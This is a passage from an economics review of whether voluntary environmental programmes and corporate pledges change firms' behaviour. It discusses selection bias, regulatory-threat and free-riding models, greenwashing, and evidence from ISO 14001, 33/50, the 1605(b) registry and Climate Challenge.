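Reviews that pool many studies support the weak version more than the strong one. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, combined 58 papers from around the world and found that regulation had a positive effect on green innovation overall. This supports only the weak version, since it concerns innovation rather than profit, though they treat it as confirming the Porter hypothesis. On the strong version, Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation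 on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, conducted a meta-analysis of 103 publications and described little consensus on how far regulation produces innovation that raises profits. The OECD, which cites their work, also calls the evidence inconclusive and notes that results differ between studies of countries, industries and firms.

Strict environmental rules can raise a country's average productivity by driving out its least productive firms and shifting production to more productive ones, even if no surviving firm gains from polluting less. A finding that strict rules raise a country's productivity is therefore poor evidence that a company would profit from making a voluntary commitment.

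Ambec and colleagues mention the economist David Popp's explanation for why case studies look so much better than averages. The returns to research are very uneven, so a few projects can save far more than the regulation cost while the typical project does not. Dow could therefore save money with its new process even if regulation were a net cost for industry as a whole.

Defenders of the strong version can reasonably object that most of these studies cover badly designed regulation, but the objection holds only if they can say what good design is before they see the results. On present evidence, we think profitable opportunities to cut pollution exist but are too scattered for us to assume that any given commitment will pay for itself.

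### Profits before and after certification

Companies with certified environmental management systems are often more profitable than those without. Going beyond the law may raise their profits, but companies also choose whether to seek certification, and profitable ones can more easily afford it. *ISO 14001 certification and financial performance* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Molina-Azorín and Dick, 2011) reviewed 25 statistical studies of environmental effort and business performance. Most reported a positive link, but few considered that the profits might have come first.

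Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues used company accounts from Spain's Basque Country for 2000 to 2005 to compare the profitability of 268 firms with ISO 14001 certificates and 7,232 without. Return on assets, which is profit as a percentage of everything the company owns, averaged 5.9 per cent for certified firms and 4.3 per cent for uncertified firms. This gap does not by itself show that certification raised profits.

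They then separated out the years before each firm obtained its certificate.

| | Average return on assets | Sales growth over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Firms already certified | 5.6% | 43.5% |
| Firms that would gain a certificate by the end of 2005 | 6.2% | 61.1% |
| Firms without a certificate throughout | 4.3% | 36.9% |

The future adopters were already doing better than other firms, and at least as well as those that had a certificate. A company's profits before certification cannot result from holding the certificate, so this is strong evidence of selection bias in the simple comparison.

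Certified firms were also much larger on average. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues therefore matched 98 firms certified between 2001 and 2005 with 98 that were not, pairing firms of similar size in the same sector. At the time of certification, the adopters' return on assets was 2.1 to 2.2 percentage points higher. Afterwards the gap narrowed by 0.3 points a year, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Sales showed no significant gain either.

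Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues attribute the gap at certification to selection and the later trend to the certificate. We think this division is too simple, because a benefit that arrived at once, such as a contract with a customer who insists on ISO 14001, would be part of the gap at certification and so be mistaken for selection. In another of their tests, profitability was higher in the year of certification and lower in the year after. The comparison with future adopters is better evidence for selection, because it does not assume that the certificate has no immediate effect.

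The study gives managers little reason to expect either higher or lower profits from certification. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suggest that savings may on average have covered the cost of certification. Financial accounts do not show whether certified firms pollute less.

The Basque results may not hold elsewhere, and researchers are still studying whether certification improves financial performance or financially stronger firms are more likely to get certified. Carrillo-Labella, Fort and Saïsset (2026) examine this question for food and farming businesses in *The selection and treatment effects of ISO 14001*, and describe it as unresolved.

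### What a voluntary programme could add

A company can usually make some cuts in pollution that save money and others that don't. Suppose a plant could cut its releases by 100 tonnes. Its managers know that 40 tonnes of the cuts would save money. Another 25 tonnes would also save money, but nobody at the plant has noticed. The last 35 tonnes would cost more than they save.

If the plant pledges 40 tonnes, the programme adds nothing, because the plant would have made those cuts anyway. The plant also loses nothing by signing, so the more firms know that abatement is profitable for them, the more adopters of this kind a programme will attract. Evidence that members profited from their cuts, which programmes often advertise, should therefore make us more doubtful that the programme caused the cuts, unless there is also evidence that the members had overlooked the savings.

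If the plant pledges 65 tonnes, the programme can add 25 by showing it where the overlooked savings are. The plant then gains by keeping its promise, so nobody has to force it to. Green Lights was meant to work this way. Its short payback periods are consistent with that, but also with firms joining for free advice when they were already about to replace their lighting.

Information also spreads to non-members. An engineer who learns about a better process may take it to a new employer, and suppliers will sell efficient lamps to anyone. Non-members may therefore improve too, in which case comparing them with members understates the programme's effect. Companies also have less to learn from a programme where the law already makes them look for improvements. Porter and van der Linde argue that the Toxics Release Inventory is enough to make them look, because plants that have to report their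 releases often find ways to reduce them.

Voluntary programmes might also help with some of the other reasons firms miss savings. A public deadline could help a manager who keeps putting off a good investment, if missing the deadline is embarrassing enough. An outside adviser could make it harder for a division to exaggerate the cost of new equipment. A promise is much less useful where firms hold back because rivals would copy them, since those rivals can stay out of the programme and copy anyway. An industry-wide agreement to share the cost of research might help, but only if enough firms joined.

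If the plant pledges to cut 80 tonnes, the last 15 will cost it money however well informed its managers are. A regulation would impose the same expense on its competitors, but they can avoid it by not joining a voluntary programme. The plant will make those last cuts only if its managers care about more than profit, or if breaking the promise would cost more than keeping it.

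## Regulatory threat, reputation and sanctions as reasons to keep a commitment

A company that breaks a costly promise might face a law that the promise was holding off, or lose the trust of customers and neighbours. The programme might also penalise members that fall short.

### The threat of a law

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator and a polluting firm that try to agree on how much the firm will cut. If they fail, the legislature may impose a cut anyway, with a probability p that the model takes as given. In the simplest case, where the firm cares only about its expected costs, it will accept a voluntary target if

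cost of the voluntary target ≤ p × cost of the mandate

If a firm faces a 30 per cent chance of a mandate that would cost it $10 million, its expected cost is $3 million, so it will agree to spend up to that much to avoid it. If the chance falls to 10 per cent, it will agree to spend no more than $1 million. Segerson and Miceli likewise find that a stronger threat generally produces a larger voluntary cut in pollution.

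A firm facing a 30 per cent chance of a mandate may be able to make more than 30 per cent of the mandated cut for the same expected cost, because the first cuts are usually the cheapest. Suppose the mandate would require a cut of 100 tonnes at a cost of $10 million, so the firm's expected cost is $3 million. If costs rise with the square of the cut, the firm can cut about 55 tonnes for $3 million. Without an agreement, the regulator can expect a cut of only 30 tonnes on average. Any agreement between 30 and 55 tonnes therefore gives the regulator a larger expected cut and the firm a lower expected cost. Segerson and Miceli show that when there is only one firm, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists.

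However, the threat that persuades a firm to sign may have weakened by the time the firm has to pay, so commitments whose costs come late are most at risk. Suppose a mandate would cost a firm $10 million, and an election reduces the chance of one from 30 to 10 per cent. The firm's expected loss from a mandate falls to $1 million, so it can expect to save $2 million by breaking a promise to spend $3 million. If it has already spent $2.5 million, finishing costs only $500,000, so it does better to keep its promise.

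Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, models a firm that can sign an agreement and then break it. Few voluntary agreements are legally binding, so the regulator can punish the firm only by asking the legislature for a law, which takes time. The firm keeps its promise if

cost of the promise ≤ δ × (cost of the law + cost of lobbying to weaken it)

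where δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the firm gives to later costs. If the law would cost $8 million, lobbying would cost $2 million and δ is 0.5, the firm will keep a promise that costs up to $5 million. A firm with a δ of 0.1 will keep one that costs up to $1 million. It may still sign a more expensive one, simply to delay the law.

In Glachant's model, a voluntary agreement looks better compared with a law when polluters can easily persuade legislators to weaken the law. But firms also have less reason to keep the agreement, because the law that would punish them for breaking it is weaker.

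### Free-riding under an industry-wide target

Governments often threaten a whole industry with regulation rather than one firm. If enough companies cut their pollution to prevent it, the others escape it too, without paying for any cuts. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate the problem with two identical firms. Each emits 10 units and earns $100, and cutting x units costs a firm x² dollars. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16, and will impose a tax of $4 per unit emitted if the firms do not reach that target voluntarily. Under the tax, each firm would cut 2 units at a cost of $4 and pay $32 in tax, leaving it with $64.

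| | Firm B joins | Firm B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A joins** | A earns $96, B earns $96 | A earns $84, B earns $100 |
| **Firm A stays out** | A earns $100, B earns $84 | A earns $64, B earns $64 |

If both firms join, either can gain $4 by leaving the other to make all the cuts. The remaining firm must then cut 4 units and earns only $84, but it won't quit, because the tax would leave it with $64. In the stable outcome, one firm joins and the other free-rides.

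The same arithmetic applies to larger industries. Suppose there are ten such firms and the regulator wants emissions to fall from 100 units to 80. If four members each cut 5 units and the other six firms do nothing, each member earns $75, which is better than paying the tax. Three members would each have to cut almost 7 units and would earn less than $64, so the agreement would collapse if any of the four left. Dawson and Segerson prove that, with identical firms, there is always a stable group that meets the target, and that it is the smallest group whose members do at least as well as under the tax. But the cuts cost society more than necessary. In the ten-firm industry they cost $100, compared with $40 if every firm had cut 2 units.

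Comparing adopters with non-adopters in this industry would overstate the programme's effect, even though the firms are identical. Adopters cut 5 units each and non-adopters cut none, but without the programme the tax would have made every firm cut 2 units. The programme therefore makes each adopter cut 3 units more and each of the six non-adopters cut 2 units less, which leaves the industry's total emissions unchanged.

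Some of the model's assumptions are optimistic. Its firms know that the agreement will fail if one more of them leaves, and they are certain that the tax will follow. Even so, none of the ten firms joining is also a stable outcome, since no firm could meet the target alone. Segerson and Miceli are less hopeful about agreements with several firms, and conclude that free-riding can make them less likely.

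### A reputation that members share

*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) uses the idea of a club to explain why firms might join programmes that have no law behind them. Members gain a good reputation that non-members cannot use, and one member's use of it leaves no less for the others. A customer who knows little about a particular chemical plant may still trust the programme's logo.

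The same ignorance gives members a reason to shirk, which means enjoying the club's reputation without keeping its promise. Suppose a club has 50 members, keeping the promise costs each of them $1 million, and the reputation is worth $2 million to each if they all keep it. One shirker reduces the value of the reputation by a fiftieth, or $40,000 per member. The shirker saves $1 million and loses $40,000, while the other members together lose almost $2 million. Every member has the same incentive, and if they all act on it, the reputation becomes worthless.

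Monitoring, public disclosure and expulsion each address a different part of this problem. Monitoring identifies the members that are shirking, but doesn't by itself give them a reason to stop. Disclosure lets outsiders blame the shirker instead of the whole club, but works only if they care enough to act. Expulsion stops the shirker from benefiting from the club's reputation. In the example, a shirker that expects to be expelled if caught risks losing $2 million to save $1 million, so the threat deters it if an audit has roughly an even chance or better of catching it.

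These measures are hard for a trade association to adopt, because it depends on its members' fees and a company that dislikes the rules can leave. Many of Responsible Care's members did business with chemical distributors, whose association went further than the chemical makers' association did. According to Nash, the National Association of Chemical Distributors set up a code in 1991 and suspended several companies that missed the deadline for their first self-assessment. In 1995 it ended the memberships of three companies that refused to let an outside body check their policies. After voting in 1998 to require on-site audits, it ended nine more memberships for similar refusals. The chemical makers' association said it had never expelled a member.

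The distributors had a commercial reason to accept stricter rules. Responsible Care required chemical makers to check how distributors handled their products, so distributors faced a separate audit from each supplier. A single audit that every supplier accepted would be less work, and a distributor that failed to satisfy a supplier could lose that supplier's business. Nash suggests that codes may work best when large companies enforce them on their trading partners.

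The distributors' association says it has expelled members but does not name them, so customers cannot easily use the information. The expelled companies had refused checks rather than failed them. By April 2000 auditors had completed more than 120 visits and required only three companies to have another.

Expulsion also creates a selection problem. If a programme expels its worst members, the average record of those that remain improves even if none of them has changed. A researcher who compares current members with non-members will mistake this improvement for an effect of the programme. Researchers can avoid this error by following every original member, including those that later left.

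### Nuclear operators and their regulator

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations runs an unusually demanding system of self-regulation. American nuclear utilities founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, because they realised that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Its inspectors visit and grade each plant. The institute shares the grades with the industry's chief executives but not with the public, so a poorly run company is embarrassed in front of its peers.

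Nuclear companies also have reason to heed the institute because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, can fine them or close their plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of the institute, shows how much this threat mattered at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. The institute had criticised the plant's management for years with little success. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then pressed the company's board for change, and the top executives left.

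A nuclear operator that ignores criticism from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations may have to answer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whereas a member of a code without penalties can usually ignore criticism and carry on as before. It is hard to say how much safer the institute has made American nuclear plants, because every nuclear utility in the country belongs to it, leaving no non-adopters to compare, and because the commission also changed its own rules after Three Mile Island.

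### Lighter inspection for 33/50 members

A regulator can also reward firms for joining a programme. The EPA said that members of 33/50 would get no relief from normal enforcement. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) tested whether members got relief anyway, using data on 319 manufacturing firms and their 1,257 facilities from 1989 to 1995.

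Firms that regulators had watched closely were more likely to join. An enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 raised a firm's chance of joining by about 12 percentage points, in a sample where about half joined. Innes and Sam also estimate that by 1995 membership had reduced a facility's chance of being inspected in a given year by 26 per cent. Using a different model, they estimate that it reduced the number of inspections by 37 per cent. They estimate that the chance of enforcement action was 44 per cent lower.

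The evidence on inspections is suggestive but not conclusive. The average number of inspections per facility rose by the same amount for members and non-members, and the large fall for members appears only after Innes and Sam adjust for size and other differences. They tested for selection on unmeasured traits and found no sign of it, so they did not correct for it. But regression to the mean could produce a similar pattern if some firms joined after an unusually high number of inspections.

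Lighter inspection also gives facilities more reason to join a programme than to keep their commitments. It encourages members to cut pollution only if regulators withdraw it from those that don't, and the study does not test whether regulators did so. It does not seem to attract every facility, since applicants to Performance Track cared no more about avoiding inspections than other facilities did.

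Innes and Sam nevertheless estimate that membership reduced firms' releases by more than 45 per cent of members' average releases in 1990. Other estimates for 33/50 are much lower, and some studies find no effect. To account for selection, Innes and Sam used fixed effects for each firm. They also used their statistical model of which firms joined to correct for unmeasured traits that might affect both joining and pollution.

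Correcting for which firms chose to join makes the programme's estimated effect larger, because the correction implies that members would otherwise have released more pollution than their measured characteristics suggest. The correction predicts who joined partly from past inspections and enforcement actions. But a firm that had just faced enforcement action might well have cut its pollution without the programme, in which case the correction is unreliable.

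A simpler problem is that the model measures releases in pounds, weighted by toxicity, and its adjustment for each year assumes that members and non-members would have cut the same number of pounds without the programme. Members' releases in 1990 were almost eight times those of non-members. If both groups would have cut by a third anyway, the members' larger cut in pounds would look like an effect of the programme equal to nearly 30 per cent of their 1990 releases. The model's controls for size may remove some of this error. Between 1991 and 1995, releases fell by an average of 50 per cent at member firms and 34 per cent at the others, a much smaller gap than the one in pounds.

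The timing also raises doubts. Between 70 and 85 per cent of the estimated effect came in 1992, the first full year after the firms joined. Some companies may have acted quickly because they had pledged to, but others may already have had projects under way.

### Metal finishers facing a new rule

Metal finishers, the small workshops that plate and coat metal parts, could join a voluntary programme while facing the threat of regulation. In 1995 the EPA proposed limits on the industry's wastewater. It launched the Strategic Goals Program with the industry's trade associations at the end of 1997 and proposed stricter limits in 2001. Members promised to meet targets by 2002, including a 50 per cent cut in metals released to air and water. They received free audits and technical help.

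Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009), in *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, compared air emissions at 65 members and 134 non-members before and after the programme. Average emissions fell by 7 per cent among members and 56 per cent among non-members, but a few very large polluters dominate the non-members' average. After adjusting for differences between facilities, Brouhle and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the programme over the whole period.

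Until 1999–2000, members cut less than non-members, though the difference was significant in only one of two tests. After that, they cut more than non-members. Brouhle and colleagues suggest that members may have been trying to head off the stricter rule, but the programme's own deadline was also approaching, so the later cuts could equally have come from firms hurrying to meet their targets.

To deal with selection, Brouhle and colleagues estimated each facility's probability of joining and used it in place of the facility's actual decision. They treated this probability as an instrumental variable, which affects a facility's conduct only by affecting whether it joins. The estimate relied partly on how strict each state's environmental rules were and how much its residents gave to environmental groups. Both could affect emissions directly, so the method probably removes only some of the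 selection bias.

Brouhle and colleagues report stronger results for the regulatory threat, which they link to cuts by both members and non-members. They measured the threat by the change in the share of a facility's emissions that came from chemicals the proposed rule would cover, and found that facilities where this share fell made larger cuts overall. But suppose a plant emits 60 pounds of covered chemicals and 40 pounds of others, and cuts the covered ones by 30 pounds because a new solvent is cheaper. The covered share falls from 60 to 43 per cent and total emissions fall by 30 per cent, even though the threat had no effect. The measure therefore cannot separate cuts made because of the threat from cuts made for other reasons. A better measure would be each facility's exposure to the rule before the cuts began.

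In February 2003 the EPA exempted metal finishers from the final rule after finding that it would close half of the industry's independent workshops. If the threat of regulation had been holding emissions down, they should have risen again after the exemption. The study's data end in 2003, which is too early to check whether they did.

### Who checks the promise

Even without threatening a new law, regulators can affect whether a firm keeps its commitments. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to police their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them closely, and less likely if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record.

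The finding on explicit threats concerns a different situation from the threat model, though the two seem to conflict. In the model, breaking the promise brings the threat back. But a facility that commits to settle an immediate problem with its regulator may face little further risk once the problem has passed, so it has less reason to keep its commitment. Selection could also explain part of the result, because regulators do not choose at random which facilities to watch or threaten, and those they threaten may be less able to improve.

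Outside certification is another way to check whether members keep their commitments. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides, whose meta-analysis found that non-members did better than members overall, also compared programmes with and without it. Members that monitored themselves did clearly worse than non-members, but members certified by an outside body did not differ significantly from non-members.

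This fits the club theory's prediction that unmonitored members will shirk, but it fits adverse selection just as well. Pooled results also carry over any selection bias in the original studies. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to follow the same members before and after a programme introduced outside checks.

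## Greenwashing: when a commitment replaces action

A company can benefit from a promise it doesn't keep if nobody checks. Symbolic adoption means formally adopting a commitment without doing the work it requires. Greenwashing means presenting environmental conduct as better than it is, through selective disclosure or empty promises. The two often occur together, since a company that has done nothing under a programme may still advertise its membership, but a company can also greenwash without joining anything.

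Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, define the term more narrowly, as disclosing good news about a company's environmental or social record while withholding bad news, so that the company looks better than it is. Under this definition, a company can greenwash without saying anything false. They cite Royal Caribbean, which presented its advanced wastewater treatment as a sign of progress. Only 3 of its 26 cruise ships had the equipment, and those ships sailed in Alaska, where the law set the strictest standards in the industry. Marquis and Toffel (2012), in *When Do Firms Greenwash*, similarly describe firms that report their relatively harmless impacts and so appear transparent while hiding their true performance.

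### How greenwashing differs from selection

Splitting the gap between adopters and non-adopters into an effect and a selection bias works only if the companies' figures are accurate. Suppose they may not be. Let Y be the percentage by which a company actually cut its emissions, and R the percentage it reports. The gap in reported cuts then has three parts:

reported gap = effect on adopters + selection bias + (E[R − Y | D = 1] − E[R − Y | D = 0])

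The gap in reported cuts between adopters and non-adopters includes the amount by which adopters overstate their cuts, minus the amount by which non-adopters do. Suppose adopters report cutting emissions by 30 per cent but actually cut them by 22 per cent, and would have cut them by 20 per cent without the programme. Non-adopters cut theirs by 15 per cent and report it correctly. Of the reported gap of 15 percentage points, 2 are the effect of the programme, 5 are selection bias and 8 are overstatement.

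Selected adopters do perform well, even if the programme is not the reason, so a customer who wants a clean supplier gets one by choosing them but not by choosing a greenwasher. A better comparison group can reduce selection bias, but correcting for overstatement requires better data on what the adopters did.

Symbolic adoption is easy to confuse with selection because in both cases joining does not change the company's behaviour. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, define symbolic cooperation as participation without an improvement in performance. A plant that had already done everything a programme required before joining would also fit that definition. To show that adoption was symbolic, a researcher therefore needs evidence that the company did not do what it promised.

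### Why firms tell half the truth

Lyon and Maxwell model a firm that can hide facts but cannot lie about them. It has two activities, such as two plants, and each turns out to be an environmental success or a failure. A success adds u to the firm's market value and a failure adds a smaller amount, d. Everyone knows r, the probability that a plant succeeds. When the firm reports, the probability that the manager knows how a plant has turned out is θ. If the firm reports nothing about a plant, investors therefore can't tell whether the manager is hiding a failure or has no news.

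In Lyon and Maxwell's model, an activist investigates any firm that reports one success and nothing about its other plant. With probability α the activist uncovers the truth, and if the firm was hiding a failure, the activist imposes a penalty P, perhaps by starting a boycott. The penalty is for hiding the failure, not for the failure itself. Lyon and Maxwell think activists often behave this way. They note that at the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists denounced BP, which advertised its efforts on global warming, while Exxon, for years a prominent climate change sceptic, attracted less attention.

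The manager's choice is difficult only when the manager knows that one plant succeeded and the other failed. The firm can then disclose both results, disclose only the success, which is greenwashing, or say nothing. Suppose a success is worth $10 million, a failure is worth nothing, and the manager has a 50 per cent chance of knowing how each plant turned out. The table applies the model to two firms, one whose plants succeed 90 per cent of the time and one whose plants succeed 30 per cent. It shows the value investors would put on the two plants, minus the expected penalty αP, with the best choice in bold.

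| Expected penalty | Plants' success rate | Disclose both | Disclose only the success | Say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 90% | $10.0m | **$17.2m** | $16.4m |
| $1 million | 30% | $10.0m | **$10.8m** | $3.5m |
| $5 million | 90% | $10.0m | $14.0m | **$15.5m** |
| $5 million | 30% | **$10.0m** | $8.0m | $3.5m |

When the expected penalty is $1 million, both firms greenwash. Investors value the better firm's undisclosed plant at $8.2 million, less than the $9 million they would put on a plant they knew nothing about, because they suspect the firm may be hiding a failure. Adding $10 million for the disclosed success and subtracting the expected penalty gives the firm $17.2 million.

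When the expected penalty rises to $5 million, both firms stop greenwashing, but only the poor performer becomes more open. Investors expected little of it, so it gains a lot by reporting its success and loses little by admitting its failure. The better firm goes silent because investors already expected it to succeed, so it would lose much more by admitting a failure than it would gain by announcing a success. The penalty therefore reduces what the public learns about the better firm.

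If the expected penalty is at least u − d, no firm greenwashes, and a firm with one known success and one known failure discloses both when

r < 1 / (2 − θ)

and otherwise says nothing. With θ at 0.5, firms whose plants succeed more than two-thirds of the time stay silent. As θ approaches 1, the threshold also approaches 1 and almost every firm discloses, because investors no longer believe that a silent manager has no news. An environmental management system such as ISO 14001 should raise θ, since it requires a firm to track its impacts. Lyon and Maxwell see this as a reason for governments to encourage such systems even if they do not reduce pollution. In the model, firms have no incentive to install one themselves, since it would make their silence look suspicious.

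The model also implies that how much a company discloses is a poor guide to its performance. Good performers have more good news to report, but under pressure they are also quicker to disclose nothing when their record is mixed. This may be why some studies that Lyon and Maxwell cite find that dirtier firms disclose more, while another finds that cleaner firms do. The same caution applies to scoring AI companies on what they publish.

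The evidence that pressure makes poor performers disclose is stronger than the evidence that it silences good ones. Lyon and Maxwell cite work by Reid and Toffel on the Carbon Disclosure Project, through which investors press companies to report their emissions. Reid and Toffel found that shareholder resolutions were more likely to lead to disclosure at firms in environmentally sensitive industries, such as oil and transport, than at other firms. Lyon and Maxwell's evidence that good performers stay silent comes mainly from interviews in which managers said they avoided promoting their good works for fear of seeming self-serving. The managers may well have been right about the risk, but such interviews do not show how much information the public lost.

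The model also treats a firm's chance of success as fixed, so it leaves out a possible benefit of punishing greenwash. Fear of exposure might lead a company to clean up its second plant.

### Reported cuts and actual emissions in the 1605(b) registry

Researchers look for greenwashing by comparing what a company says with a record it does not control. They could do this for American electric utilities because many reported voluntary cuts in greenhouse gases to one part of the government, while all the major ones had to report their fuel use to another.

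The voluntary reports went to a Department of Energy registry called 1605(b), after the section of the Energy Policy Act of 1992 that created it. A company could use its entries as evidence of its reductions, which might have earned it credit under a later climate law. According to the Department of Energy's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006), the original 1994 rules were "intentionally flexible" to attract as many participants as possible. Waste360's *MARKET REPORT* counted 222 companies and organisations that had reported 1,882 projects by the time the registry published its data for 2000.

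Participants could choose which gases to report and whether to report for the whole company or for individual projects. For the baseline, they could choose any year from 1987 to 1990, an average of those years or a hypothetical figure, according to *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), a University of Michigan announcement of early results from research by Eun-Hee Kim and Thomas Lyon.

Companies that report emissions savings project by project can easily mislead without lying. Suppose a utility upgrades one power station, which saves 200,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and runs another for longer hours, which adds 500,000 tonnes. The utility can truthfully report a project that cut emissions by 200,000 tonnes, even though its total emissions rose by 300,000 tonnes that year.

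In *Strategic environmental disclosure*, Kim and Lyon (2011) compared the emission cuts that utilities reported with their actual emissions. In an early version of the paper, they checked eight years of registry reports against the detailed fuel data that utilities must give the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Of 550 reports, 323 (59 per cent) came from utilities whose emissions had increased. In the published paper, participants as a group reported reductions while their emissions rose, and non-participants' emissions fell. Lyon blamed lax and inconsistent reporting rules and did not accuse the companies of lying.

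Comparing a company's report with its own fuel records needs no control group, so selection cannot bias it. But the comparison only works if both figures measure the same thing, and here they may not. Suppose a utility's emissions rise from 10 million tonnes to 11 million because its customers want more power, and would have risen to 12 million without its new wind farm. The utility can honestly claim a reduction of one million tonnes against a hypothetical baseline. Assessing additionality requires this kind of counterfactual comparison, but a company that picks its own baseline has an incentive to pick a high one. According to the University of Michigan, participants did tend to face growing demand.

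Growing demand also complicates the comparison between participants and non-participants. If expanding utilities were more likely to join, participants' emissions would have risen faster than non-participants' even without the registry. Kim and Lyon therefore also looked at carbon intensity, or emissions per unit of output, which does not rise just because a utility sells more electricity. They found that participation had no significant effect on how a firm's carbon intensity changed.

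The result for carbon intensity is the most damaging to the registry, because demand growth cannot easily explain it. But carbon intensity would not reflect some genuine projects. The registry also accepted projects that avoided or absorbed emissions, and a utility that plants trees or helps its customers insulate their homes does not burn less fuel per unit of electricity. So the evidence is strong that the registry misled anyone who took its reports to mean that participants' emissions were falling, but much weaker that the individual projects were worthless.

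Kim and Lyon also found that participants tended to be large firms under strong regulatory pressure. In the published paper, pressure from environmental groups made firms less likely to join, which Kim and Lyon take as a sign that the groups saw the registry as greenwash. According to the 2007 announcement, however, participants were more often in states with many members of environmental groups. The relationship appears to have changed direction between versions, so it is weak evidence.

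Even a compulsory record can be inaccurate. At a workshop summarised in EPA's *Benefits of Environmental Information Disclosure* (2011), the economist Linda Bui presented evidence that state pollution-prevention programmes had reduced the toxic releases recorded in the Toxics Release Inventory by 3 to 9 per cent over time. She also asked whether the programmes had changed pollution or only the way facilities reported it. Fuel records are probably more reliable, because a utility has to buy the fuel and account for the cost.

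In 2006, the Department of Energy revised the registry's rules to require participants to report reductions for the whole company. That made it harder for them to report only their best projects, but companies with poor results could still decline to take part.

### Early and late joiners of Climate Challenge

Many utilities also took part in Climate Challenge, an agreement between the Department of Energy and the electricity industry that ran from 1995 to 2000. The Clinton administration was considering a limit on greenhouse gas emissions with tradable credits, and the utilities wanted to show that a law was unnecessary. Each participant set its own target for 2000 and reported its progress every year. Participants faced no penalty for missing their targets and could leave at any time.

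By the end of the programme, participants had signed 124 agreements, which covered about 60 per cent of American utilities' generation and carbon emissions. Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied 132 large investor-owned utilities. Of these, 62 helped to negotiate the programme's rules and then joined at a ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995, 21 joined later, and 49 never joined.

Early joiners faced more political pressure than other utilities. Their states' members of Congress voted more often for environmental measures, and the firms spent more on dealing with regulators. They were also more likely to belong to the industry's trade association and to be among the largest sellers of electricity in their states. They had invested more in air pollution controls than other utilities, while late joiners had invested less than the firms that stayed out.

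Utilities that joined late could avoid criticism by signing an agreement that they were free to abandon. Nine months after the ceremony, the Council on Economic Priorities, a non-profit organisation, put Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. By October 1996 the Department of Energy was announcing that participants had pledged cuts of more than 44 million tonnes of carbon equivalent, so a new member might expect nobody to notice if it contributed nothing.

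Delmas and Montes-Sancho accounted for selection much as Brouhle and colleagues did for metal finishers. They estimated each utility's probability of joining early or late, then used those estimates to help explain its carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt-hour from 1996 to 2000. Participants as a whole did not differ significantly from non-participants. Early joiners had significantly lower emissions than non-participants, but late joiners did not. Delmas and Montes-Sancho conclude that early joiners cooperated in substance and late joiners only symbolically.

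The size of the estimate for early joiners casts doubt on that conclusion. It implies that joining early would have cut a utility's emissions from 0.69 tons per megawatt-hour in 1996 to 0.204 tons in 2000. This 70 per cent fall would mean replacing most of a typical utility's coal-fired generation in four years. Delmas and Montes-Sancho describe it as a relative decrease of 14.1 per cent, which is about 70 per cent divided by five years.

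A likelier explanation is that the analysis compares levels of emissions, not changes in them. Early joiners may already have been cleaner producers, in which case the result reflects selection rather than an effect of the programme. The model adjusts for the share of power each utility generated from fossil fuels, but that measure doesn't distinguish coal from natural gas, and coal emits roughly twice as much carbon dioxide for the same power. A utility that burned gas throughout the 1990s could therefore look like a success for the programme without having changed anything.

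The evidence that late joiners were symbolic members is also weak. There were only 21 of them, so the estimate is compatible with emissions anywhere from about 0.24 tons per megawatt-hour lower than non-participants' to about 0.63 tons higher. Their low spending on pollution controls suggests that they were less committed to the environment before they joined, but much of that equipment, such as scrubbers and tall smokestacks, deals with pollutants other than carbon dioxide. The finding that participants as a whole did no better than non-participants is less surprising, because an earlier study of 50 large utilities, which Delmas and Montes-Sancho cite, also found no significant difference over the programme's first two years.

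### Disclosing carbon to investors

Companies also make climate commitments to investors. The Carbon Disclosure Project asks companies to publish their emissions and explain how they manage those emissions, and it keeps the answers in a searchable database. *Which Type of Sunlight is the Best Disinfectant* (Matisoff, 2011) matched participating firms with similar firms outside the project and compared how emissions at their power plants changed. It used the same method to study state laws that require companies to report their carbon emissions.

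Participation in the Carbon Disclosure Project was associated with a fall in the plants' carbon intensity, while the state laws had no such effect. Neither affected total emissions. Intensity can fall without lowering the total if a plant generates more power. A plant that cuts its emissions per megawatt-hour by 9 per cent and generates 10 per cent more electricity, for example, emits almost exactly as much as before. A company could then advertise the fall in intensity and leave out the total, which would be greenwashing in Lyon and Maxwell's sense even though the improvement was real.

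Matisoff expected the project to do better than the state laws because investors can use its data more easily. He also thought that collecting the information could lead managers to find savings they had missed, as the Porter hypothesis suggests. But companies under the state laws also had to collect emissions data, and their intensity did not fall, so collecting data does not seem to be enough. He concludes that participation reflects changes managers were making in how they handled carbon. If so, joining may have been a sign that a company was improving rather than the cause, which would make this another example of selection.

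Many corporate climate targets fall due a decade or more after the company announces them, which makes them harder to check than yearly disclosures. Until the deadline, researchers have no result to compare with the promise, and the company can revise the target or stop mentioning it. Researchers therefore need to follow every target from its announcement, including those that companies later drop, just as they need to follow members that leave a programme.

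### Why a missed target may not be greenwashing

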